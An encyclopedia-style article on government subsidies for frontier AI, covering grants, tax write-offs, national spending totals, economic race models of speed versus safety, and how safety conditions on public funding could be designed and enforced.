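# Public subsidies for frontier AI and safety conditions on the funding

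## Public money for AI and the conditions attached to it

Public subsidies for artificial intelligence (AI) are the grants, tax reliefs, loans, land, computing time and share purchases that governments use to lower the cost of building or running AI systems. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists government-backed projects that aim to make a country less dependent on foreign AI. It excludes the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries. The index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

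Governments fund AI partly to keep up with one another, and this competition could push developers to build faster and spend less on safety. Governments can also attach conditions to their support, including safety requirements. How much they can ask for depends on the size and form of the support and how badly the recipient needs it.

### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. About 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, and companies from those two countries have built virtually all of the top-ranked models.

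Safety investment is whatever a developer gives up to reduce the risks of its systems. It includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, securing it against theft, and alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue what its developers intend. It also includes monitoring a model in use and staged release, in which a small group gets access before the public. Staged release and long testing may take little money but a lot of time, so a developer's safety budget can understate its safety investment.

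A subsidy is a financial contribution by a public body that gives the recipient an advantage it would not get on the market. If an agency buys chatbot licences at the going price, lends at commercial interest rates or leases out public land at market rent, its financial contribution is not a subsidy, because the recipient gains no such advantage. EU law and world trade law each add further tests, including whether the support favours particular companies or industries.

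A safety condition requires the recipient to reduce the risks of an AI system in order to receive or keep public support.

### Forms of support

The simplest form of public funding is a grant, which the recipient does not have to pay back. South Korea's science ministry funds a consortium under SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, to train a Korean language model with 519 billion parameters. The CNAS entry for the project does not list the amount of funding, and it shows that SK Telecom bought the chips itself.

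Government loans and loan guarantees lower the interest a company pays, often at little immediate cost to the budget. With a guarantee, the state promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. A US executive order of July 2025 on data centres directed the Commerce Department to offer "loans and loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives, and offtake agreements" to qualifying projects. The White House science office had announced no further details when Chen reviewed the policy in *The Big AI State* for the research institute Data & Society, so the loans may not yet have been made. OpenAI asked for further support in October 2025, urging the administration in a letter to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

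Land and power are a third kind of help. The US Department of Energy has picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky, for private AI data centres. Whether this is a subsidy depends on the rent. A developer short of sites and electricity might value quick access much more than any discount on the rent.

Governments also provide computing time directly or help pay for it. The EU's AI Factories open public supercomputers to outside users. Shenzhen covers up to half of companies' computing costs from an annual fund of 500 million yuan (about $70 million), and Beijing sets aside 100 million yuan a year, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). A related tool is off-take, a buyer's advance commitment to purchase part of a facility's future output, in this case computing time. Off-take gives the builder a predictable income to borrow against.

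A government can fund a company by buying shares in it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, is closer to frontier AI than Intel because it develops models as well as data centres. A share purchase includes a subsidy only to the extent that the state pays more, or accepts worse terms, than a private investor would.

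### Tax relief and the US law of July 2025

The largest American support for AI comes through the tax code. Under the law that President Trump's supporters call the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, in force since July 4, 2025, companies may deduct the full cost of equipment, including data centre servers, in the year they start using it, and the full cost of domestic research in the year they pay for it (Congressional Research Service, *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*). Under the earlier rules, they could immediately deduct only 40 percent of equipment costs in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026, and had to spread research costs over five years (House Ways and Means Committee, *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America’s Economic Growth*, 2025).

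An immediate write-off changes when a company pays tax more than how much it pays. If a profitable company spends $1 billion on research, deducting it all at once cuts this year's tax bill by $210 million at the 21 percent federal rate. Deducting it in five equal yearly parts cuts the bill by $42 million a year, which also comes to $210 million. The company gains by getting the money sooner. At 8 percent interest, the five yearly savings are worth about $181 million today, so the immediate write-off is worth about $29 million more, or 3 cents for each dollar of research.

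The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates costs for Congress, put the ten-year cost across all industries at $363 billion for the equipment write-off and $141 billion for the research write-off, as Brosy reports in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*. Brosy notes that much of the cost is temporary, because companies that take deductions now can't take them later. More than $87 billion of the research cost falls in fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal (2025). The equipment estimate drops to $219 billion if the older tax cuts are assumed to have continued anyway, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

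Still, a company that invests more every year can keep pushing its tax bill into the future. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026), in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, liken this to an interest-free loan from the tax office. They found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together saved $15.3 billion in 2025 through faster depreciation and $13.8 billion through the research write-off. Microsoft saved close to $12 billion through depreciation alone, according to Groz (2026) in *The American Prospect*.

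Most of the companies on these lists own data centres. Anthropic, a specialist developer, was still unprofitable under standard accounting rules in November 2026, and a company without taxable profit has nothing to deduct from. It can carry its losses forward, but in the meantime it gains mainly if its cloud suppliers pass on some of their savings through lower prices, which they don't have to do. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which businesses receive a subsidy for each unit of a model they use, and finds that the model's developer can offset the benefit by changing its fee and how adaptable it makes the model.

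### National totals

No two of the available national figures count the same thing, and adding them up would be a mistake.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US federal awards related to AI at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Grants made up $15.9 billion, and the rest was contracts and similar agreements, mostly with the Defense Department. A contract at a fair price is a purchase rather than a subsidy. In 2024, grants came to about $5 billion, four-fifths of it from the health department and the National Science Foundation, which mostly fund universities and medical research. Very little of the total looks like a subsidy to a frontier developer.

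The tax figures are far bigger and much less specific to AI. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group critical of corporate tax breaks, counted $75 billion in federal tax savings for five companies in 2025: $18.7 billion for Microsoft, $18.4 billion for Alphabet, $17.4 billion for Amazon, $13.7 billion for Meta and $6.8 billion for Nvidia. The total includes deductions for employees' stock options and a low rate on certain export income, which these companies would have received without building any data centres. The amount that subsidises AI is therefore smaller, and nobody seems to have isolated it. The tariff exemption for computer equipment is another indirect subsidy, which cost the budget an estimated $19 billion in 2025, according to Chen.

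In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion ($11.4 billion) of public money for seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Companies had yet to bid for the money. Stanford HAI found a smaller sum, $3.7 billion, in public AI contracts across European countries from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain. Those figures are award values, often the ceiling of a long contract, and exclude grants. Britain has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, according to *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026).

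China's public spending on AI is the hardest to measure. Government guidance funds, which are state investment funds that buy into companies alongside private money, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. That total includes capital the funds may one day recover. The one figure for 2025 is weak because it comes from an anonymous website, Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map*. The site carries a forecast of 600 to 700 billion yuan of AI capital spending, with up to 400 billion (some $56 billion) from government. Official statements may not be reliable either. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracks industrial subsidies through what firms receive instead of what governments say they give. It counted $108 billion for 2024, slightly below the 2023 peak, and describes subsidies as at their highest level since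 the global financial crisis, largely because of China, according to Reuters' *Global subsidies rebound, especially in China, OECD says* (2026). Those figures cover 15 industries and do not separate out AI.

Among other states, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that CNAS found in public documents. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). An investment abroad may be a commercial investment in a foreign company, with no subsidy involved. CNAS warns that its totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, is much smaller, with a budget of over 103 billion rupees (a little more than $1 billion) for computing, models and education.

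Such lists regularly include announcements of private investment. President Trump launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX to build data centres. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the US government as a partner and counts the project among national programmes, but Chen correctly calls it a private venture without public funds. France's €109 billion of "investment commitments" is likewise a total of what investors have promised. The €200 billion headline figure for InvestAI, the EU's 2025 initiative, is a target for investment of every kind, and the €10 billion of July 2026 is a better indication of how much public money is being committed.

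### What developers can raise without the state

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reported for the Associated Press that the company sold roughly 956 million of the 980 million shares, which comes to about $79 billion for the company. The sale broke the record SpaceX set in June, when it raised about $75 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

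One company raised in a day roughly seven times what the EU was offering for all seven gigafactories, and more than fifteen times what the US federal government awarded in AI grants in all of 2024. The gap is similar across the industry, with Stanford HAI putting private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025.

Spending plans are on the same scale. Anthropic has committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months, according to Ortutay. Britain's £500 million would cover three or four days of spending at the twelve-month rate. The commitments also make the company dependent on new capital, since it will probably run out of cash quickly without it. A fall in the stock market could therefore make public money much more attractive to frontier developers than it was in November 2026.

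### Why leverage depends on the alternative

A company will accept a subsidy with conditions only if the deal beats its best alternative. Let S be what the support is worth to the company, C the cost of meeting the conditions, and A the net value of the best other offer. The company accepts if S − C is greater than A, so a funder can only impose conditions that cost the company less than S − A.

A $1 billion subsidy that required $300 million of audits and extra testing would be worth $700 million to a company. The company would accept it if nobody else were paying. If another government offered $800 million with no conditions, the company would go there instead, and the first government could have asked for no more than $200 million of safety work. Rival subsidies thus weaken safety conditions even when no official wants less safety. Such subsidies are fairly common. Chen notes that Dean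 Ball, the main author of the White House's AI Action Plan, has written that subsidised finance is the minimum for being considered in some countries.

The value of a subsidy to a company depends partly on the company's access to private capital. A company that can borrow or sell shares on good terms values a dollar of subsidy at about a dollar. For a company that cannot, the subsidy may decide whether a project happens at all, which makes it worth more than its cash amount. Smaller developers in Europe or Asia are in this position more often than the leading American companies, so a safety condition on cash grants would mainly bind the companies furthest from the frontier.

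Governments can also offer developers electricity. Chen observes that American data centres do not lack private capital, and that electricity is the biggest obstacle to building more of them. A state that can supply a site with power years earlier than the market would is offering something that developers cannot easily buy with money from a share sale. To find safety conditions that might influence the richest developers, I would look at electricity supply before grants.

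A safety condition that covers only the subsidised building costs the company little, but one that covers every model the company releases could cost it more than the subsidy is worth, in which case a rich company would decline the money.

### Four kinds of condition

Entry conditions decide who may receive support. A funder could require a recent independent audit of a company's safety claims before considering its application. These conditions are easy to enforce because the funder still holds the money. But they are checked only once, at the start, and a developer may train several new models during the life of a data centre. They can also serve purposes other than safety. The US order on AI exports, for example, allows officials to favour data-centre projects in countries whose regulation suits American AI companies.

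Performance conditions require the recipient to do something during or after the funding period. For example, Intel's agreement with the US government commits it to keep delivering chips to the Defense Department. A safety condition of this kind might require a developer to test each new model before release and report serious incidents. These conditions most directly target the behaviour a funder cares about, but someone has to keep checking compliance, which for a frontier model takes scarce expertise and access to the company's systems.

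Some conditions restrict what the money can be spent on. Shenzhen's programme pays only for computing, and a funder could similarly reserve part of a grant for security or testing. But a company that already planned to spend $200 million on testing can use public money for that, move its own $200 million to faster training, and meet the condition without doing any additional safety work. To prevent this, the funder would need to know what the company would have spent anyway and require more than that.

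Repayment conditions set out what happens when a recipient breaks the other funding conditions. They usually give the funder a right to take back money already paid, called a clawback. Without a clawback, a funder that has paid out a one-off grant depends on the recipient's goodwill to meet any performance conditions. A funder that provides continuing support has less need of a clawback because it can end a lease, shut off computing time or withhold the next instalment.

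The only condition on the big American tax write-offs is that the money be spent on qualifying equipment or research. Any company that meets the definition gets the deduction, so no official can bargain with it over safety. The research provision also lets large companies speed up deductions for work they did before the law passed, and those deductions cannot affect how that work was done. Congress could write a safety requirement into the statute, but it would apply to every taxpayer who claims the deduction, including sausage makers and breweries, unless lawmakers found a way to single out AI.

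## Whether subsidies weaken safety: models of an AI race

Public money can affect safety even without conditions, because it changes how much computing developers can buy and how hard they compete. Economists study this competition with race models, in which developers divide resources between speed and safety while each tries to finish first. Most race models leave governments out, so the explanation for why states subsidise comes from an older theory about exports.

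### Why rival states keep subsidising

*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984) shows why a country might gain from subsidizing its exports. In ordinary trade theory, the country loses, because its taxpayers fund lower prices for foreign buyers. The paper's model has two firms in different countries that sell the same product to a third country. With only two sellers, the price stays above cost, and each sale earns a profit that the other firm could have had.

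The government moves first and promises its firm a subsidy for each unit it exports. This lowers the firm's costs, so it does best to sell more than before, whatever the rival does. The rival expects this and cuts its own output. The subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders in the same country. The country gains the profit its firm takes from the rival, less what it loses through the lower price. The firm could not do this alone. If it announced extra output at its old costs, the rival would not believe it, because the extra output would reduce the firm's profit.

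*Strategic Trade Policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) illustrates the problem with an example in which the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus compete. Each country earns 25 if neither government subsidises. A European subsidy of 6 raises Airbus's profit by 16, leaving Europe with 35 after the cost of the subsidy, and reduces Boeing's profit to 5. If both governments subsidise, the two firms sell more aircraft at lower prices and each country ends up with 10.

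| | Europe does not subsidise | Europe subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| **US does not subsidise** | US 25, Europe 25 | US 5, Europe 35 |
| **US subsidises** | US 35, Europe 5 | US 10, Europe 10 |

Each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does. It gets 35 instead of 25 if the other holds back, and 10 instead of 5 if the other subsidises. So both subsidise and earn 10 each, though they would earn 25 each if neither did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Spencer and Brander think governments could escape it through a binding trade agreement, or through repeated dealings in which each holds back in the hope that the other will too.

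The table leaves out any harm from the technology. Suppose each subsidy also speeds up a risky technology and causes expected harm worth 8, split equally between the two countries. If one government subsidises, it now gets 31 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. Subsidising is still the better choice for each government, because each counts only the half of the harm that falls on its own country. The two countries end up with 4 between them, instead of the 50 they would have had if neither had subsidised.

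*International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) had already made the argument for research subsidies, which resemble AI funding more closely than export subsidies do. Both governments again subsidise, even though the firms already do more research than they need to produce their output at the lowest cost. But the result depends on the foreign firm doing less research when the domestic firm does more. If the foreign firm also does more, the home country should tax research instead.

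AI developers may well match their rivals' pace. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, when one company credibly commits to a slower and safer pace, its competitors slow down too, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). If companies also speed up when a rival does, a subsidy for a national company makes its foreign rivals faster and shrinks the profit the government hoped to capture.

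The profit argument for subsidies has other limits that apply to any industry. Governments need to know a lot about an industry to tell whether a subsidy or a tax would help, they may subsidize declining firms, and raising the money distorts the rest of the economy. But states also fund AI for military reasons and to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and those motives can sustain a subsidy race where the profit argument fails.

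### When cheaper computing lowers safety

A model can show how a subsidy affects safety only if it lets developers choose how much safety to buy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which likens its two-player race to the one between the United States and China, takes the rate of safety learning as given and equal for both sides. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager let developers choose how much safety to buy and treat a subsidy as a discount on computing power.

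Each developer buys computing at a set price and splits it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance that all developers produce. The winner gets a prize of 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost. Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by departing alone. Two formulas describe what the computing buys:

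performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means four-to-one odds, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure the developer's productivity, and the exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with more computing. The key number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is zero, a stronger model is no harder to make safe than a weak one. The value of θ can also be negative, as with self-driving cars, where customers will not buy a product that performs well but crashes.

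If the developers are identical, a higher price for computing raises safety when θ is greater than α/β and lowers it when θ is smaller. A subsidy cuts the price, so it lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller.

The reason is clearest when a developer spends the discount evenly, doubling its computing for both safety and performance. The extra safety work multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^α, while the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. At a θ of 1.5, the odds fall by about 16 percent, a factor of 2^(−0.25). At a θ of 0.5, they rise by about 19 percent. The paper's introduction reverses the condition, but the algebra and the numerical results support the version given here.

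Whether cheap computing weakens safety depends on a number that nobody has measured for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which a model's helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the model grew, which suggests cheaper computing could help safety. But those experiments concerned harmful answers, which customers can see and complain about. Customers are much less likely to notice that a model would be hard to control if it became more capable, so developers have less commercial reason to fix that.

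### Subsidising one developer

Governments usually subsidise their own companies and not foreign rivals. In the model, giving one of two equal developers a discount on computing can lower overall safety at first, then make safety almost certain as the discount grows. A small discount makes the favoured developer a stronger competitor but leaves the race close, so the developer puts much of the extra computing into performance. This lowers safety unless θ is quite low. A very large discount leaves the rival barely able to compete. The favoured developer then no longer has to hurry and can use its cheap computing on safety.

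This result should not encourage a government to build a national champion. It assumes that the developer cares only about winning a prize of fixed size. A company that gains from each improvement in its models, even without rivals, would keep pushing performance after the race was over. The discount would also have to be enormous. An ordinary national programme is small compared with what the leading developers already plan to spend on computing, so it gives one of them at most a small edge, which is riskier than a large one. If two rival states subsidise their own champions equally, neither champion pulls ahead. Both face cheaper computing, and safety falls whenever θ is above α/β.

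Choosing the recipient carefully helps only in some cases. Jensen and colleagues modelled a half-price discount in a race where one developer was twice as productive as the other. At moderately high values of θ, subsidising the more productive developer was the best policy, because it widened the gap between them and eased the pressure on the leader. At still higher values, no subsidy was best. At low values both developers are willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap can push the weaker one to cut corners.

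A government might instead subsidise the developer that takes safety more seriously. In the model, this improves safety if the other developer believes that safety is very easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. When the difference in attitude is modest, the subsidy often lowers safety, because the less careful rival responds to the added competition by cutting back on safety and the careful developer may be unable to make up for it. In many cases where developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is better for safety, because the more worried one will sacrifice less safety to catch up.

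Jensen and colleagues could not prove these claims algebraically, so they solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held every time. The model also assumes that developers know everything about one another and cannot enter or leave the race. Ruling out new entrants makes the model less suited to studying subsidies, since many national programmes aim to create new developers.

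Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn focus on the entry of new firms. In their model, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms join. When there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers have enough for both safety and capability work. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The model also supports the case for a public AI project that puts safety first, partly because private competitors respond by being more careful. A programme that spreads money over many new national developers adds competitors instead, although the effect on the frontier is probably small while those developers remain far behind it.

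### Paying for safety directly

A funder can avoid some of these problems by paying for safety instead of for computing in general. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of a follow-up paper with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three policies in the same model. The first lowers the price of computing for safety research only. The second has an independent auditor check developers' spending plans and subsidises all their spending if the plans reach a set level of safety. The third has no subsidy but penalises developers that fail the audit. All three do better than a general computing subsidy, and the two that use audits can be much more effective than the safety-only discount, in both safety and cost.

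Part of the likely reason is that a developer can spend the money it saves through a safety discount, or through a grant reserved for testing, on performance. The certified subsidy instead depends on a result, the safety level the developer will reach *after* receiving the money. Without that rule, a funder could reward a developer for its careful record, and the new money could then draw that developer into the race.

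Developers might even welcome penalties for cutting corners on safety. If each would prefer a safer race but fears that the others won't be careful, a penalty that applies to all of them removes that fear. This also explains why some companies ask for regulation while spending billions to move faster.

Jensen and colleagues report a 2021 study by The Anh Han and co-authors that compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Its results suggest that both can reduce risk under some conditions, but only the taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation.

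*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about subsidies in a very different setting, one without a race. One model provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agencies pay for the mistake. The provider benefits from safety only because the agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model. Bargaining gives the provider only part of the value of that safety, so it may invest too little.

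Tsoy compares the trade-offs of audits, fines and subsidies without strictly ranking them. Audits and fines raise safety investment without a subsidy budget, but they cut profits, and a very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but they have to be funded.

It also matters who gets the subsidy. While the agencies still do some safety training of their own, subsidizing the provider doesn't raise total safety, because the agencies cut back as the provider does more. The money should then go to the agencies. Once they have stopped their own training, only a subsidy to the provider raises total safety.

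These results cover everyday errors, which become rarer with more training data. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that audits work perfectly, which removes the hardest part of enforcing a condition on frontier developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, however, finds that in a related model, weak rules that apply only to the businesses adapting a general model can lower safety, whereas suitable standards for both those businesses and the general model's creator can benefit everyone. Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect and attributes the difference to a simpler cost formula and the lack of competition among the businesses. Until this is settled, a funder would be wise not to place all its conditions on the company that uses the subsidised model.

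### What safety audits leave out

The policies discussed so far fund or require more safety work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much that achieves if developers can still go as fast as they like.

The model follows three identical labs through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. A racing lab puts 50 percent of it into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. At that pace the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. These two figures are assumptions rather than estimates, and Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting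 group. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent, so slowing down usually helps.

Gan measures a lab's reluctance to slow down by the least reduction in danger that would make it accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab this is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much a head start helps in winning the prize. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a prize share of one half and κ at 7.5 percent a month, the result is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A rule that set the same pace for all three labs would require only 0.25 percent. The first term is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates.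 The second term reflects the business it hopes to take from the others.

| Case in the model | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

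The 69-month figure comes from a scenario in which the industry almost stops capability research, which no government has come close to requiring. The common rule with at most a year of delay is a more useful guide to policy, and it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. The 18-month figure is weak evidence, because Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at exactly the assumed speed.

Gan then models a requirement that every lab spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, five times the starting share. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. The chance would fall to 4.1 percent if a common rule also set the pace. Without one, the labs offset part of the gain by racing faster in response to the extra safety, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, they would finish in about 16 months instead of 18.

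That response is probably too strong. Safety and research together use all the computing, so the labs in this case serve no customers. They can do this only because their goals don't include income from customers. A real developer needs that income to pay for its chips and would have to cut something else. I would therefore treat 53.6 percent as a pessimistic figure for what a safety quota achieves, given the model's other assumptions.

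Gan concludes by the same reasoning that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord provides for audits but does not limit speed, so each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. The audits can still lower risk by raising safety effort, up to roughly the limits in the previous paragraphs. The model does not cover how well the audits would work.

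The results depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25 percent, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and coordination is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs race at the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for this model should be higher, but these results are of little use to a reader who thinks even 12 percent is too high.

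Gan does not include subsidies, but the formula can be used to estimate their effect. A large government contract that goes only to the leading lab increases the prize. If it doubled the prize, the required reduction in danger would rise from 8.3 to about 10.8 percent a month, and the labs would race harder. Support that every lab keeps, whoever comes first, increases the value of staying in business. If it doubled that value, the required reduction would fall to about 5.8 percent a month. So public support that does not depend on leading the field should do less harm to safety than a contract for the winner, even if the two cost the same.

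A condition that binds only one company also has a limited effect. In the model, when one lab cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two go from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of the reduction when all three labs adopt the same restraint. A national subsidy programme normally reaches only some of the leading developers, so its conditions could not be expected to have the full effect of a common rule.

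### When a developer accepts a condition and keeps to it

A developer accepts a safety condition only if the value of the support, S, minus the cost of complying, C, is greater than the value of its best other offer. After taking the money, it decides separately whether to comply.

Let F be the sum at stake, meaning everything the developer would lose if the funder caught it breaking the condition. F can include a clawback, future instalments and fines. Let p be the chance of detection. A developer that complies ends up with S − C. One that does not comply saves C but expects to lose p × F, so it ends up with S − p × F. Compliance pays when

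p × F > C

Suppose a grant is worth $100 million, the required safety work costs $30 million, and the funder can take back the whole grant if it catches the developer skipping that work. Complying leaves the developer with $70 million. With a 50 percent chance of detection, cheating leaves it with $50 million on average, so it complies. With a 20 percent chance, cheating leaves it with $80 million on average, so it has a reason to cheat. The two choices are worth the same at a 30 percent chance.

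With a 20 percent chance of detection, the company would need to have more than $150 million at stake for compliance to be worthwhile. The funder could raise the amount at stake by adding a fine or the prospect of further support to the clawback. It could also improve detection, which may be cheaper. A funder can easily see whether a company delayed a public release, but it needs access to internal records to check how much computing went into safety research.

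Wrongful accusations also weaken a condition. If a compliant developer has a chance q of losing the money by mistake, compliance is financially worthwhile only when (p − q) × F > C. In the example, with a 50 percent chance of catching a cheating company and a 25 percent chance of punishing an innocent one, the expected gain from complying is $25 million, less than the $30 million cost. Vague safety standards increase q, so they can undermine a condition even when the penalties are severe.

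The cost C includes lost time, which can be by far the largest part for a frontier developer. In Gan's model, falling one month behind two equal rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, that month would cost about $16 billion, more than the EU is offering for all seven of its gigafactories. The model's numbers are illustrative, but they suggest why a condition that delays the release of a leading model is harder to enforce with grants than a condition on security or reporting.

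*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model of an AI race, in which developers work through a series of rounds. Those that ignore safety move faster but risk a disaster of their own, and in any round they may be found out and lose that round's earnings. In a short race, unsafe developers who move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones take over unless their risk of disaster is above 78 percent, though everyone would be better off with safe development whenever that risk is above 33 percent. The chance of being found out affects neither threshold, because the final prize in a short race is worth far more than the earnings from any one round. In a very long race, safe development wins when detection is likely enough.

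A penalty limited to current support is a poor deterrent when developers believe the decisive breakthrough is near, because the grant then looks small compared with the prize for winning. To deter such a developer, the funder would have to put the prize itself at risk, for example by denying later government contracts to a company that breaks the safety conditions, or by cutting off the electricity and computing it needs to finish.

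### What has happened so far

Direct evidence shows that competition between companies affects their safety commitments. In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. Under the revised policy, it would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." The promise now depends on the company's position in the race, as the race models predict. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has warned that pressure to outpace rival companies or nations can lead to reckless decisions.

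This evidence concerns what Anthropic promised. It does not show that Anthropic did less safety work or that government money played any part in the decision. Competition between nations was part of the background, but a state can add to that pressure without subsidies, through military plans, export rules or speeches.

The closest case involving public money is a dispute over a purchase. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut back its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, though critics argued that its agreement left wide scope for military use. So a government can use its spending to pressure a company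 that restricts how customers use its AI, and a competitor can quickly take the business. But buying a service at a market price is not a subsidy, and limits on use are different from testing or alignment research. The public response also favored Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

Nobody appears to have shown that a subsidy in the strict sense, such as a grant, a tax break, cheap land or free computing, led a frontier developer to test less, cut its safety staff or release a model sooner. Nobody seems to have shown that subsidies left safety unharmed, either.

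The effect of subsidies on safety would be hard to isolate. Developers do not report safety work in a common form, and their budgets do not capture all of it. There are few frontier developers, and private investors supply most of their money. The US tax law of July 2025 offers a possible comparison, because it helped Alphabet much more directly than Anthropic. If funding without safety conditions weakens safety, Alphabet's safety work should have declined relative to Anthropic's after that date. But even a clear difference would be weak evidence, with so few companies and so much else changing in the industry.

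## EU state-aid control and the Dresden chip plant

The European Union has the kind of binding agreement that Spencer and Brander think could end a subsidy race. A member state may not give a company support that distorts competition inside the EU unless the European Commission, the EU's executive body, approves it first. Although the rules exist to protect competition, not safety, they let an outside body block a subsidy, hold the recipient to its promises and order the money back. Enforcing a safety condition would require a body with the same powers.

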